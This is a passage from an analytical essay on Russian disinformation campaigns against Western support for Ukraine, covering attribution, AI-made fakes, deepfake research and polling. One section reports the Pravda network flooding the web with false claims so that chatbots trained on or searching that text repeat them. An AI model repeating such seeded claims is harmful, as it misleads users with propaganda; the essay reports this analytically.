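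Researchers usually attribute Dougan's sites to Storm-1516, but Lyndell attributes the yacht story to Doppelgänger because of a folder that hackers obtained from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind Doppelgänger. The agency's staff had collected reposts of the yacht story and articles debunking it for the Presidential Administration, Putin's executive office, under the title "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group". The two operations may have worked together on the story, or the agency may have taken credit for someone else's success, since it was reporting to the people it worked for.

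More recent stories rely on imitations of real outlets. In November 2025, a copy of the Daily Express website carried an article claiming that Friedrich Merz had severely injured a worker at Lydd airport in Kent while piloting a private plane, and had promised money to keep it secret. The operators attributed the article to a real Daily Mail journalist and added a video of the supposed victim, "James Okafor". In *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense*, Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) report that an airport manager told them there had been no such accident and no such employee.

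Anonymous accounts on X usually start spreading a Storm-1516 story, and pro-Kremlin influencers then share it with their followers. The Lydd story drew 7.8 million views from 1,410 posts on X and Telegram in four days. Two days after it appeared, the German parliament passed a budget that raised aid to Ukraine for 2026 by €3 billion. Huet and colleagues call the timing notable, but the alleged accident had nothing to do with aid, and two days is very little time to change a budget vote. If the operators had the vote in mind at all, they probably hoped to damage Merz in general.

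### Doppelgänger and its paymasters

The Doppelgänger operation copied news websites, gave the copies addresses similar to the real ones, and filled them with invented articles. NewsGuard names the Social Design Agency and a partner firm, Structura, as the organisers. It classes the operation as "Kremlin-backed", a term it uses only for operations that the Kremlin is known to fund directly.

According to the hacked correspondence between the agency and the Presidential Administration, the administration set up the team in 2022 under Sergei Kiriyenko, its first deputy head, and Ilya Gambashidze, the PR specialist who founded the agency. Its task was "natively promoting Russian narratives in unfriendly countries". The team has hundreds of staff, who call themselves "ideological troops" and "social architects". They include Foreign Ministry employees and graduates of MGIMO, the university that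 trains Russian diplomats. Some write fake stories in several languages, designers make deepfakes, and political strategists use AI to identify the most sensitive issues in each country.

One assignment from early June 2024 called for material to discredit the Paris Olympics, including guides on how to protect oneself from terrorism and infections. Such a guide might persuade people that Paris was dangerous without containing a single false statement. dekoder's *„Nuklearpsychose erzeugen“* (2026), a German account of the same investigation, takes its title from a similar instruction, "generate nuclear psychosis".

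Some of the work took place offline. In November 2023 Russian agents painted Stars of David on buildings in Paris, and the team's bots spread photographs of them, according to Lyndell. The photographs were genuine, and viewers were wrong only about who had painted the stars and why.

The agency also put the graffiti in its folder of results. The folder shows what the organisers told their superiors, and they had an obvious interest in looking influential. They counted even a newspaper article exposing a fake as proof of impact. RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026) describes a case in which press coverage made a Russian campaign look large. In the summer of 2026, French media widely reported fakes about the presidential hopefuls Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal, but very few internet users had seen them. The agency's reports are therefore good evidence of its aims but not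 of its effects. Lyndell, who had access to the correspondence, concludes that the team has had more failures than successes.

#### Real people on a disguised channel

A second hack exposed RRN (Recent Reliable News), a site that presents itself as an independent news outlet. In *Revealed*, an article for the British outlet The Nerve, Cristo (2026) reports on a catalogue of RRN's interviews with more than 500 people from over 50 countries. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, led the investigation. According to Cristo, ANO Dialog, a non-profit set up by the Russian government, coordinates "original brands" such as RRN, while the Social Design Agency runs clones of existing outlets and large numbers of bots.

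The interviewees included legislators, retired senior officers from NATO countries, academics, a French farmer and a writer on UFOs. Lembit Öpik, a former Liberal Democrat MP, said that the West obviously could not win in Ukraine. His opinion is not disinformation, and many people who have never heard of RRN share it, but RRN concealed from its audience, and apparently from some of its guests, who ran the channel. The investigators contacted more than 60 interviewees, most of whom did not answer or said they could not remember who had arranged the interview.

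These interviews are an easier alternative to the "synthetic authoritative figures" of the war deepfakes. An interview with a real retired officer needs no voice cloning and has no visual errors, and the officer will confirm the quotation if a journalist calls.

### Matryoshka, or Operation Overload

Matryoshka mass-produces short videos, which usually carry the logo of a real news organisation and an invented quotation from a celebrity or expert. NewsGuard estimates that Matryoshka produces about seven fake reports a day, and Novaknown estimates around a dozen videos a day, posted on X and Telegram. Most are low quality, and few people watch them.

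Recorded Future (2024) calls it Operation Overload and describes how it also produces fake fact-checks. The company found that the operation's attempts to disrupt the French elections and the Paris Olympics in 2024 attracted little attention on social media or in the press. The operators also imitate the organisations that monitor them, including NewsGuard, according to its report *Russia's Latest Target*.

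With so many attempts, an occasional success is likely. In July 2026 a fake edition of a Euronews programme used an AI-generated voice to claim that Zelensky's parents had received $11 million. It drew millions of views, and Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation attributed it to Matryoshka. AI suits this approach because generating a narrator's voice in any language now costs almost nothing, so the operators can keep going even after hundreds of failures.

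Researchers have published much less about who runs Matryoshka than about who runs the other two operations. Recorded Future calls it "Russia-aligned", which describes whose interests it serves but not who funds it.

### How investigators attribute an operation

In 2022, James Pamment and Victoria Smith set out a framework for attribution for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia. The framework divides evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual types.

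Technical evidence includes web addresses, servers, payment records and the data attached to files. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) maps three layers of websites: a central hub, fronts that pose as independent outlets in particular countries, and clones of established media. When the authorities seize the hub's address, the operators move it to one with the same name but a different ending (for example, ".net" instead of ".com"). This is strong evidence that the same people run the old and new sites, but it doesn't show who they are or who employs them.

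Behavioural evidence comes from the methods a group repeats. Since June 2025, Storm-1516 has published false stories under the names of at least nine real French journalists, each time using much the same sequence of fake site, anonymous accounts and influencers. An investigator who sees that sequence again has reason to suspect the same team, but an imitator could copy it from the detailed descriptions that researchers publish.

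Contextual evidence includes the language the makers use, what they seem to know, and who would benefit. For example, the videos of young Polish women contain Russian syntax, and a French official told Huet and colleagues that the people behind Storm-1516 "know us very well" and read the French press. This is usually the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because many people who don't work for Russia want the West to stop arming Ukraine, and a French or German opponent of aid would also know the local debates very well.

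Outsiders can check only some of the evidence. Anyone can look up a website's registration date, but only X knows which devices and internet connections an anonymous account uses, and only an intelligence service is likely to have intercepted messages. Governments therefore often announce a conclusion without publishing all the evidence for it, and outsiders have to decide how far to trust them.

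Leaked messages and invoices can link a website to a state because they name people. But hackers can alter a file or slip a forged one among thousands of genuine ones. In Dougan's case, Correctiv and The Insider both examined the data, and it agrees with what the US Treasury had said two years earlier. A forger would have known about the Treasury's statement, but would have had to invent years of chatter about residence permits, borrowed money and internet censorship.

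Analysts attach a level of confidence to their conclusions. High confidence normally means several good, independent kinds of evidence agree. Moderate confidence means the conclusion is plausible and the sources are credible, but gaps in the evidence leave room for another explanation. Low confidence means the evidence is thin or contradictory. These levels describe the quality of the evidence, so an analyst can have high confidence that something is merely likely.

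By that standard, confidence should be high that the Russian Presidential Administration directed Doppelgänger, because the technical evidence and the internal correspondence agree. Confidence should also be high that a GRU officer supported Dougan's websites in 2022 and 2023, but only moderate that the GRU directs all of Storm-1516's current work. Matryoshka's method and content point to Russia, but there is less public evidence that a state pays for it.

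Attributing a single fake is harder still. An analyst may be sure an operation is Russian but unsure whether a particular video belongs to it. This is probably one reason the EEAS left so many incidents unattributed.

### What the operators use AI for

Storm-1516 needs a constant supply of ordinary articles for its websites, because a site with only one shocking story looks suspicious, and language models can write them. According to Recorded Future, the network created at least 200 new fake media sites between March and September 2025, aimed at the United States, France and Canada, among others. The network had also begun to use open-source language models, which Recorded Future identified as versions of the American company Meta's Llama 3 without their usual restrictions.

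Meta cannot cut off someone who runs Llama on their own computers, whereas a commercial service can close an account. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts linked to Doppelgänger that had used its models to write and translate comments and articles. The switch to Llama therefore made the operation harder to disrupt, but did not necessarily make its stories more persuasive. Recorded Future saw only marginal improvements in the network's methods.

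AI's greatest effect has been to lower costs. Chine Labbé of NewsGuard said that "it costs nothing to create a fake news site using AI". A handful of people with a language model can now produce as much text as the building full of employees who wrote posts and comments for the Internet Research Agency.

Some operations also try to influence AI models. The Pravda network, about 280 websites run by a company in Crimea, published some 6.3 million articles in 49 languages in 2025. The articles repeated 115 false claims that NewsGuard had identified. Few people read such sites, but developers train chatbots on text from the web, and many chatbots search the web when they answer. NewsGuard found in 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's main false claims 33% of the time. It chose claims it knew the network was spreading, so ordinary questions about the war would probably produce false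 answers much less often. Newer models have also replaced those from 2025.

### The shift to France and Germany

Storm-1516 has changed its targets since European countries took over most of the cost of the war. Huet and colleagues counted its false claims, each of which may appear in thousands of posts. In 2024, 12 were about France or Germany and 11 were about the United States. In 2025, 30 were about France or Germany, 25 were aimed at Ukraine, and one was about the United States.

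A change of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 42 claims about France and Germany had been equally likely to fall in either year, 30 or more would have fallen in 2025 less than 1% of the time. The evidence for a rise within 2025 is weaker. Huet and colleagues write that the campaign "sharply ramped up", from 12 claims in the first half of the year to 18 in the second, but chance alone would put 18 or more of those 30 claims in the second half about 18% of the time.

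Huet and colleagues think that the operation shifted toward the countries funding Ukraine, as we would expect if McManus is right. Elections could also explain some of the change, since the United States chose a president in November 2024 and Germany a parliament in February 2025, and some of the German claims were about ballot tampering. They would not explain why France, which had no national election in 2025, was the target of 17 claims, more than Germany. Russia may also have lost interest in attacking an American government that had stopped paying for Ukraine's weapons. On balance, the change supports the idea that Storm-1516 chooses its targets partly by their support for Ukraine.

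Most of the claims, however, are not arguments against aid. Of the 21 about France between January 2025 and February 2026, ten attacked Emmanuel Macron or his wife, Brigitte. One was that Macron had lost a testicle in a jet-ski accident, another that he had a lower IQ than a gorilla. The French official said that the operators use sex and crime because such stories get more views. The attacks may be meant to reduce support for Ukraine indirectly, by discrediting a president who favours it.

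#### Views and viewers

In its analysis, NewsGuard says the campaign against France and Germany received 274 million views on X between January 2025 and late February 2026. In the subheading, these views become "hundreds of millions of viewers", which cannot be right if the viewers were French and German, because the two countries together have only about 150 million inhabitants.

X counts a view each time a post appears on a signed-in user's screen, even if the same user has seen it before. Someone who scrolls past 20 posts about Macron and Jeffrey Epstein adds 20 views. The 38,000 posts about that story had 20.4 million views, or about 540 each. Many of those views will have come from the same people, and some of the accounts were probably bots viewing one another's posts. Others belonged to journalists, researchers and people laughing at the story. If the average person who saw any of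 the fakes saw them ten times over those 14 months, 274 million views would mean about 27 million people. The figure of ten is invented, but modest.

View counts also don't show where viewers live or whether they read past the first line. They are still useful for comparing fakes on the same platform. For example, they suggest that a typical Storm-1516 story spreads much more widely than a Matryoshka video.

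#### The 850% rise in copied media brands

NewsGuard's other well-known figure is an 850% increase in fake reports under the names of real news organisations, from 44 found in the first half of 2025 to 421 in the first half of 2026. Boursorama's *Euronews, Libération, AFP* (2026) describes the same change as a tenfold rise and adds that eight of the 15 most imitated outlets are French.

NewsGuard has since withdrawn the headline. According to Novaknown, NewsGuard said in an editor's note that the figure "may have overstated the uptick in activity", because its searches in 2025 "were not as rigorous as they have been in 2026". The number of fakes probably rose, but the size of the increase is unknown.

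NewsGuard estimates that Matryoshka produces seven fake reports a day. That would make nearly 1,300 in half a year, three times the 421 that NewsGuard counted for all three operations. Some may have imitated organisations other than news outlets, which the count leaves out, but NewsGuard still seems to have found only a sample. The count also gives a clip that nobody watched the same weight as the fake Euronews programme, which had millions of views.

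### Orders, sympathy and money

The people who spread a fake seldom all work for the state. NewsGuard calls an operation "Kremlin-backed" if it has direct Kremlin funding, "Kremlin-linked" if it has known ties to the government but no direct funding, and "pro-Kremlin" if its content matches the Kremlin's line but its funding is unclear.

Dougan worked for the Russian state without being entirely under its control, which shows how blurred these categories can be. A GRU officer gave him requests and arranged payment for his websites, yet Dougan seems to have earned very little and to have acted largely out of conviction and a liking for attention. When the Washington Post exposed his work for the GRU in 2024, he sent the article to all his friends. In March 2026, angry that Russia was blocking Telegram, he talked of a campaign against the country's internet regulator.

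The state's role shrinks as a story spreads. An influencer who reposts a Storm-1516 story may be paid to do so, may believe it or may want the attention. X pays popular accounts for engagement, so someone with no opinion about Ukraine can profit from posting about a scandal involving a president. The post looks the same in each case, and an outsider can establish the motive only from messages or payment records.

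Almost any total can overstate the Russian state's role. Huet and colleagues connect 175,000 posts and articles with the campaign against France and Germany, but not all of them came from the state. Its share may be a few dozen invented stories and some thousands of automated accounts, with other people supplying the rest. Some falsehoods useful to Russia don't start with an operation at all. The story about British prisoners came from a satirical post.

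Maitland and Lee (2025) found in *400 and Counting* that covert operations overtook Russian state media in 2025 as the largest source of the false claims about the war in NewsGuard's database. One likely reason is that the EU and several other governments have banned RT and Sputnik, the main Russian outlets for foreign audiences. Covert operations also make it easier for the Russian government to deny responsibility, whereas nobody disputes its connection to state media.

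The Straits Times' *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026) reports that in August 2026 French authorities suspected Storm-1516, which has links to Russian intelligence, of using forged documents and AI-generated voices against Glucksmann and Philippe. Moscow rejected the accusation and said that French candidates were inflating a "Russian threat" without grounds. When NewsGuard asked Dougan about Storm-1516 in February 2026, he replied, "Storm? Never heard of it." He also denies any connection with the Russian government.

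Such general denials are hard to reconcile with the payment records and the folder for the Presidential Administration. They carry more weight where the only evidence is method and motive, as with many individual videos. InoSMI, a Russian state site that translates the foreign press, published an account of the French accusation with a headline that called it pompous and claimed the French found it funny.

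## Do deepfakes deceive people or change their minds?

View counts roughly measure how far a fake spreads, but not how it affects the people who see it. Viewers may believe it is genuine. It may change their opinion of Zelensky or military aid, or their behavior, such as how they vote. It may also make them doubt genuine footage. One effect can occur without the others. Someone who believes that a Ukrainian official bought a villa may still want to send weapons, and in some experiments people thought worse of a person after watching a video they knew was fake.

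### How well people recognise fakes

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed each of 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half of the clips were made with the AI generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants correctly judged whether a clip was real or AI-generated 62.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They had predicted their score almost exactly, but they overestimated their rank among other people by about 13 percentile points.

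Viewers' accuracy depends heavily on the generator. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 people on 36 silent clips. Participants recognised as fake 79% of the clips that an early version of LTX had made from a still picture, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. A later version of LTX was the free model whose clips fooled viewers so well in the *DF26* test, so experience with one generation of software may not help much with the next.

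Participants also called 36% of the real clips AI-generated. Half of all the clips were AI-generated, and participants labelled only about 47% of all the clips that way, so the figures don't show the bias towards assuming that videos are synthetic that Sarfraz and colleagues see in them.

Other tests give different averages. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged four videos each and were right 76% of the time. They recognised 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes, and felt equally confident about both. An analysis of 56 older studies, which Müller and Choong (2026) cite in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, put average accuracy across video, audio and other media at 55.5%. Researchers choose their own clips, so these differences depend as much on the clips as on the people judging them.

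Participants in such tests know some clips are fake and look for flaws, which few people do while scrolling on a phone. One artificial feature of the tests, the proportion of fakes, may not matter much. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) varied that proportion in experiments with 2,215 people and found no statistically significant effect on how well they told fake speeches from real ones. But these tests usually remove the context, such as who posted a video, that exposed many of the fakes about Ukraine.

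#### Voices

Müller and Choong ran an online game in which 1,768 players heard English recordings, about half of them fake, and decided which were real. The fakes came from 138 voice systems, including VALL-E and commercial services. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. But they recognised only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to recognise, and players identified 61.3% of them.

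Between 2021 and 2026, players became worse at telling fake recordings from real ones, as we would expect if voice cloning had improved. In 2021 they called 73% of the fakes and 27% of the real recordings fake, a gap of 46 percentage points. By 2026 the gap had shrunk to 35 points. Players also became slightly more suspicious, since they would have called about 54% of an even mix of real and fake recordings fake, up from 50%. Müller and Choong conclude that people still hear the flaws in fakes as well as before but have become more suspicious of real speech. This is only partly right, because greater suspicion alone would have led players to catch more fakes, and they did not.

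The players chose to take part, and some of the genuine recordings came from collections that did not exist in 2021. Part of the change could therefore be due to different players or harder recordings.

### Does a fake video persuade more than text?

For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made their own deepfakes with a professional actor and industry partners. In autumn 2020 they showed American adults a news feed that mixed real stories about Democratic presidential candidates with an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren. Some people got the scandal as a video, others as audio or text. *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, a blog post about the research, reports 5,724 participants in all. It says 42% of those who saw the video believed it, compared with 44% for audio and 42% for text.

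Nieman Lab, which covered an early version of the paper, reported that people who saw the fake felt about 4.5 points less warmly towards Warren than people who saw no fake, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the effect was similar to that of other fake news and negative campaign advertisements.

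By contrast, Dan's *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), a study of 2,085 participants, found that fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice did substantial harm to politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. An Irish experiment had results closer to those of Barari and colleagues. Participants received the same false story about a well-known politician, such as the deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, as audio, video or text, and PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that the deepfakes may not have been more effective than plain text. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, lists two more experiments in which people found false messages more vivid and credible as deepfakes than as text.

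The experiments may disagree because their targets and stories differ. Voters who followed Warren through a primary campaign can judge a story against much else they know about her, but a video may be most of what they know about a less familiar politician. Still, video does not have a large and reliable advantage, which weakens the idea that AI has transformed Russian disinformation by making it more persuasive. The forged letters and copied websites about Zelensky may work about as well as a deepfake would.

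None of these experiments used a fake about Ukraine. The 2020 experiments tested deepfakes much cruder than current ones, so they may underestimate how many people a good video would fool. They are less likely to be wrong about how being fooled affects people's opinions, because someone who fully believes a false story in text is as deceived as a perfect video could make them.

### Do warning labels work?

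*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested what happens when people know that a video is fake. In two of its three experiments, Americans watched a supposedly secret recording in which an invented local official, "John Carter", admitted taking a bribe. The researchers made the video with the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab. After watching it, participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

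In the second experiment, which had 275 participants, the average rating was 2.14 for people who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 for those who first read that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". It was −0.29 for a control group for whom noise covered the confession, so the warning removed about 63% of the video's effect. Some people who still thought Carter guilty may not have believed the warning. But of the 47 participants who saw the deepfake after some kind of warning and accepted that it was fake, 21 still used its contents to conclude that Carter was guilty.

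The third experiment, with 223 British participants, used a newer AI-generated video in which an invented vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The result was much the same. Belief that she had eaten meat averaged 2.00 among people who saw a real recording without a warning and 1.04 among those who saw the deepfake with one.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, repeated the test in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. They used the commercial service Synthesia to create a witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run crash. A warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt but did not eliminate it. Even a warning combined with a voiceover about the witness's fraud convictions removed only about half the effect of an unlabelled video of a respectable witness.

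To the researchers' surprise, British participants believed the witness more when she spoke with an Indian accent than with a British one, perhaps because they could not hear the flaws in an unfamiliar accent. If that explanation is right, German or British viewers may also miss flaws in a Ukrainian soldier's cloned voice that a Ukrainian would notice.

These experiments probably exaggerate how much a labelled fake influences real opinions. Carter was invented for the experiment, so participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. As Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge, participants may also have answered as if judging a character in a story. By contrast, *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports no evidence that labelled deepfakes of Joe Biden changed attitudes towards him. Western voters have known of Zelensky for years, so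 a label may work better on a fake of him than on a fake of an anonymous soldier. But real-life labels are easier to miss than the one Spearing and colleagues used, which stayed on the screen alone for at least five seconds.

### How long do the effects last, and do people act on them?

Most of these experiments measure opinions within minutes of the video. A rare exception, in 2021, surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over about a week. In the American version, a fake soundtrack made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the rioters who had entered the Capitol. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that such videos damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realised they were fake. A week is still short compared with the time between a fake and an election.

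Research on chatbots gives some idea of how long persuasion lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked to a chatbot that tried to change their opinion on a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. A fake that someone half-watches for 15 seconds might have a smaller lasting effect. A campaign can repeat its message, but the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests that repetition may not help much.

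There is less evidence about behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political actions, in experiments that included petitions, but that changes in attitude and behaviour do not always match. A chatbot that asks for a signature is also very different from a video that makes a war look hopeless. The closest measure of behaviour for deepfakes is people's willingness to share them. Xue and colleagues found that people who were overconfident in their judgements were also more willing to share the clips, but average willingness was only 2.44 on a seven-point scale, and the clips were harmless. None of these deepfake studies measured how people voted.

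### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help people who never make one. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage of dismissing genuine evidence as a deepfake. If the flag video from Kostiantynivka was real, as Ukraine maintains, the Russian Defence Ministry was trying to gain this advantage in July 2026. Russia's denials over Bucha in 2022 show that the tactic does not depend on AI.

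*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to war crimes trials. A commander who appears on video giving an unlawful order can say that someone cloned his voice. Even if the judges reject the claim, it may delay the trial and force the prosecution into an expensive dispute between experts.

Falsely calling a true scandal fake can win a politician support, but the effect depends on whether people read about the scandal or saw it on video. In American experiments with more than 15,000 participants, politicians who did this gained an average of about 0.2 standard deviations in support when people had read about the scandal. In one experiment, opposition to the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. When people had seen the scandal on video, the excuse had no clear effect in three of four comparisons. Those video experiments ran in 2021 and 2022, before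 convincing AI video was common. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found that calling genuine video fake may now work. One newer experiment isn't conclusive, but the excuse should become more plausible as people see more good fakes.

A platform could have a similar effect by wrongly labelling a real recording a deepfake. When Clark and Lewandowsky did this with the recording of "John Carter", participants rated his guilt at 1.29 on average, compared with 2.18 among people who saw no label. A general reminder that deepfakes exist reduced the average to 1.49. In their third experiment, a false label had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

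#### What people said about deepfakes in 2022

In *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) collected 4,869 tweets from the first seven months of 2022 that mentioned deepfakes together with Ukraine, Zelensky or Putin. They removed bare news links and spam, then analysed the 1,231 remaining tweets in English, German or French.

Users called real material fake in 60 tweets and correctly identified a deepfake in 11. Many of the false accusations were about a genuine video in which Putin's hand seemed to pass through a microphone because of a recording flaw. Some users took this as proof that Putin was ill or in hiding. In another 85 tweets, users said they distrusted footage from the war, and in 21 they called the whole war a deepfake. Users also criticised the quality of the fake Zelensky surrender, and in 36 tweets they treated such a fake as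 expected.

The figures do not show that false suspicion was more common than deception. Every tweet in the sample contained the word "deepfake", and someone who believed the surrender video would have had no reason to use that word. The sample therefore leaves out most people who were deceived by a fake. Twitter users are also not a cross-section of the public, and some accounts may have belonged to Russian operations. The study does show that suspicion of genuine footage spread early in the war, when there were very few deepfakes to justify it.

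### Can a fake work without being believed?

A voter who sees a dozen obviously false videos about the war, along with reports exposing them, may decide that nobody can know what is really happening. The voter may then dismiss genuine footage of a Russian attack on civilians and see less reason to pay for Ukraine's defence. This would explain why an operation like Matryoshka keeps producing videos that fool few people, though its operators may simply be hoping that one occasionally succeeds.

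An early experiment supports the first step. Researchers showed some people deceptive cuts of a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump, and showed others the full version, which explains the trick. The researchers write in Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here* that the deceptive cuts were no more likely than the full version to make people believe Obama had said it, but left many more of them unsure whether the video was real. Twomey and colleagues point out that every group saw a deepfake, so the experiment can't show how uncertain people would have been without one.

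The later steps have much less support. Doubt can also hurt Russia, because someone who distrusts all footage from the war will also distrust a video of a Russian flag over Dobropillya. The argument works only if doubt hurts Ukraine more. That is plausible, since Ukraine needs foreign voters to keep paying, while Russia only needs them to lose interest. But people who no longer trust videos may rely more on newspapers or on their existing view of Russia, and go on supporting aid.

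The theory could become impossible to refute, because if Russia succeeds both when people believe a fake and when they reject it, no result could count against the claim. A fair test would use fakes about the war so crude that nearly everyone recognises them. Researchers would randomly assign people in a country such as Germany to watch these fakes, read news reports exposing them, or watch something unrelated. Some weeks later, they would show everyone a mixture of real and fake footage from Ukraine, and ask them which was real and whether they supported military aid.

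The argument would be much stronger if people who had watched the fakes rejected more of the genuine footage and also supported aid less. A large experiment would seriously weaken it by finding no difference between the groups, or more doubt but the same support for aid. Comparison with the group that only read news reports would show whether the doubt came from the fakes or from the publicity about them.

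### From views to changed minds

The deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender had about 130,000 views within two weeks. A simple calculation gives a sense of how many people in one Western country such a fake might persuade. Every rate in it is an assumption, not a measurement:

- The number of distinct viewers is half the number of views, which leaves 65,000 people.
- A fifth of those people live in the target country, which leaves 13,000.
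- The video persuades 1% of them.

130,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 130 people

In an electorate of 50 million, that is about one voter in 385,000. All the rates in the table are also assumptions, and a tenfold error in any of them would make the result ten times too high or too low.

| Case | Distinct viewers as share of views | In target country | Persuaded | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
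| Starting example | 50% | 20% | 1% | 130 |
| Mostly Russian audience | 50% | 2% | 1% | 13 |
| Weak fake | 50% | 20% | 0.1% | 13 |
| Very persuasive fake | 50% | 20% | 5% | 650 |
| Every rate high | 80% | 50% | 5% | 2,600 |

The persuasion rate is the hardest to estimate. Researchers usually report an average shift on a scale, which could mean that a few people changed their minds or that many moved slightly. Given how little eight weeks of AI persuasion achieved in the field experiment, a rate of 1% for a single short video may be too high. The effect would probably fade. If 40% of it lasted a month, roughly as with the chatbots, 52 of the 130 people would still be persuaded.

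A campaign of many fakes can reach far more people. Storm-1516's stories about France and Germany got 274 million views. If those views came from about 27 million people, and a fifth of them lived in the target country, persuading 1% of that fifth would change about 55,000 minds. However, most of the stories made no argument against aid.

A broadcaster can make an even bigger difference to a single fake's effect. Suppose one repeats the lawmakers' story as fact to two million viewers in the target country, and 1% of them believe it and change their minds. That adds 20,000 people, about 150 times the original figure. If the broadcaster instead exposes the video as a fake, and a third of the effect survives, as it roughly did after the warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, about 6,700 people still change their minds. The real number would probably be lower, because a news report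 can explain how journalists know the video is fake, and Dan found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. Even so, the effect of a fake with a small audience is likely to depend much more on who repeats it than on how convincing it looks.

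## Has Western support for Ukraine fallen, and did disinformation cause it?

Public support for arming Ukraine has fallen in most of the EU since 2022, but European governments have increased their aid. The largest cut in aid came from the United States after a change of president.

### What the polls show

Eurobarometer is a survey that the European Commission runs twice a year in all 27 EU countries. In summer 2022, 68% of respondents supported EU financing for weapons deliveries to Ukraine. In spring 2026, 56% did. Ukrainska Pravda, a Ukrainian news outlet, analysed nine rounds of the survey in the ten EU countries that help Ukraine most, and compared them with Hungary and Slovakia. These are some of its figures:

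| Country | 2022 | Spring 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 91% | 88% | −3 |
| Netherlands | 85% | 78% | −7 |
| France | 62% | 52% | −10 |
| Germany | 70% | 59% | −11 |
| Spain | 67% | 55% | −12 |
| Whole EU | 68% | 56% | −12 |
| Slovakia | 50% | 35% | −15 |
| Belgium | 73% | 56% | −17 |
| Poland | 91% | 70% | −21 |
| Hungary | 57% | 34% | −23 |

Support hardly changed in Sweden (now 93%) or Finland (88%), while Italians are almost evenly divided. InoSMI, the Russian state translation site, republished the article on 4 December 2026 and claimed in its headline that the EU was tired of helping. That overstates the change, since most respondents still support paying for weapons and 75% support financial and humanitarian aid. The 19-point gap between those two answers is larger than the fall in support for weapons over four years of war, so a figure for "support for Ukraine"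 can mislead readers who don't know what the pollster asked.

German support for military aid seems to have fallen quickly in 2026. DW's *Weapons, war and wavering trust* (2026) reports that a poll for the Körber Foundation found in November that most Germans oppose it. Support in the poll had fallen from 59% to 46% in a year, and 53% were against, according to *Únava z války roste. Podpora pomoci Ukrajině v Evropě klesá* (2026), První zprávy's Czech summary of a Politico article. If each poll questioned about 1,000 people, chance would rarely produce a change of more than four or five points, so the fall is almost certainly real.

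German opposition to arming Ukraine extends beyond the far right. *Most Germans now oppose arming Ukraine. Far-right voters resist hardest* (Katola, 2026) reports that 88% of Alternative for Germany (AfD) voters oppose weapons deliveries. If AfD voters made up a quarter of the sample, about 41% of the other respondents must have opposed deliveries too.

Eurobarometer had found 59% support in Germany that spring. Support may have fallen over the summer, or Germans may approve more readily of spending by the EU than of deliveries by their own government. In a November 2026 YouGov poll, which offered different choices again, 49% of Germans wanted to reduce or end aid and 39% wanted to continue it, according to UNN's *Almost half of Germans support reducing or ending aid to Ukraine* (2026). The 49% includes both people who would cut aid slightly and people who would end it immediately.

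Eurobarometer does not cover the United Kingdom or the United States. A NATO survey from June 2023 found 65% in favour of continued support for Ukraine, but "support" could mean weapons, money or sympathy, so the figure cannot be compared with Eurobarometer's 56%. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Enge Verbündete, andere Ansichten* (2026) describes falling public approval in the member states of Ukraine's accession to the EU, while most Ukrainians want to join quickly.

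### What happened to aid

According to Daily Sabah's *Military aid to Ukraine dwindles as Europe struggles to fill US gap*, donors allocated an average of €41.6 billion a year in military aid to Ukraine from 2022 to 2024, with a low of €37.6 billion in 2022. Aid in 2025 fell 13% below that average, which implies a total of about €36 billion, the lowest yet, although the Kiel Institute revises its data and adjusts for inflation.

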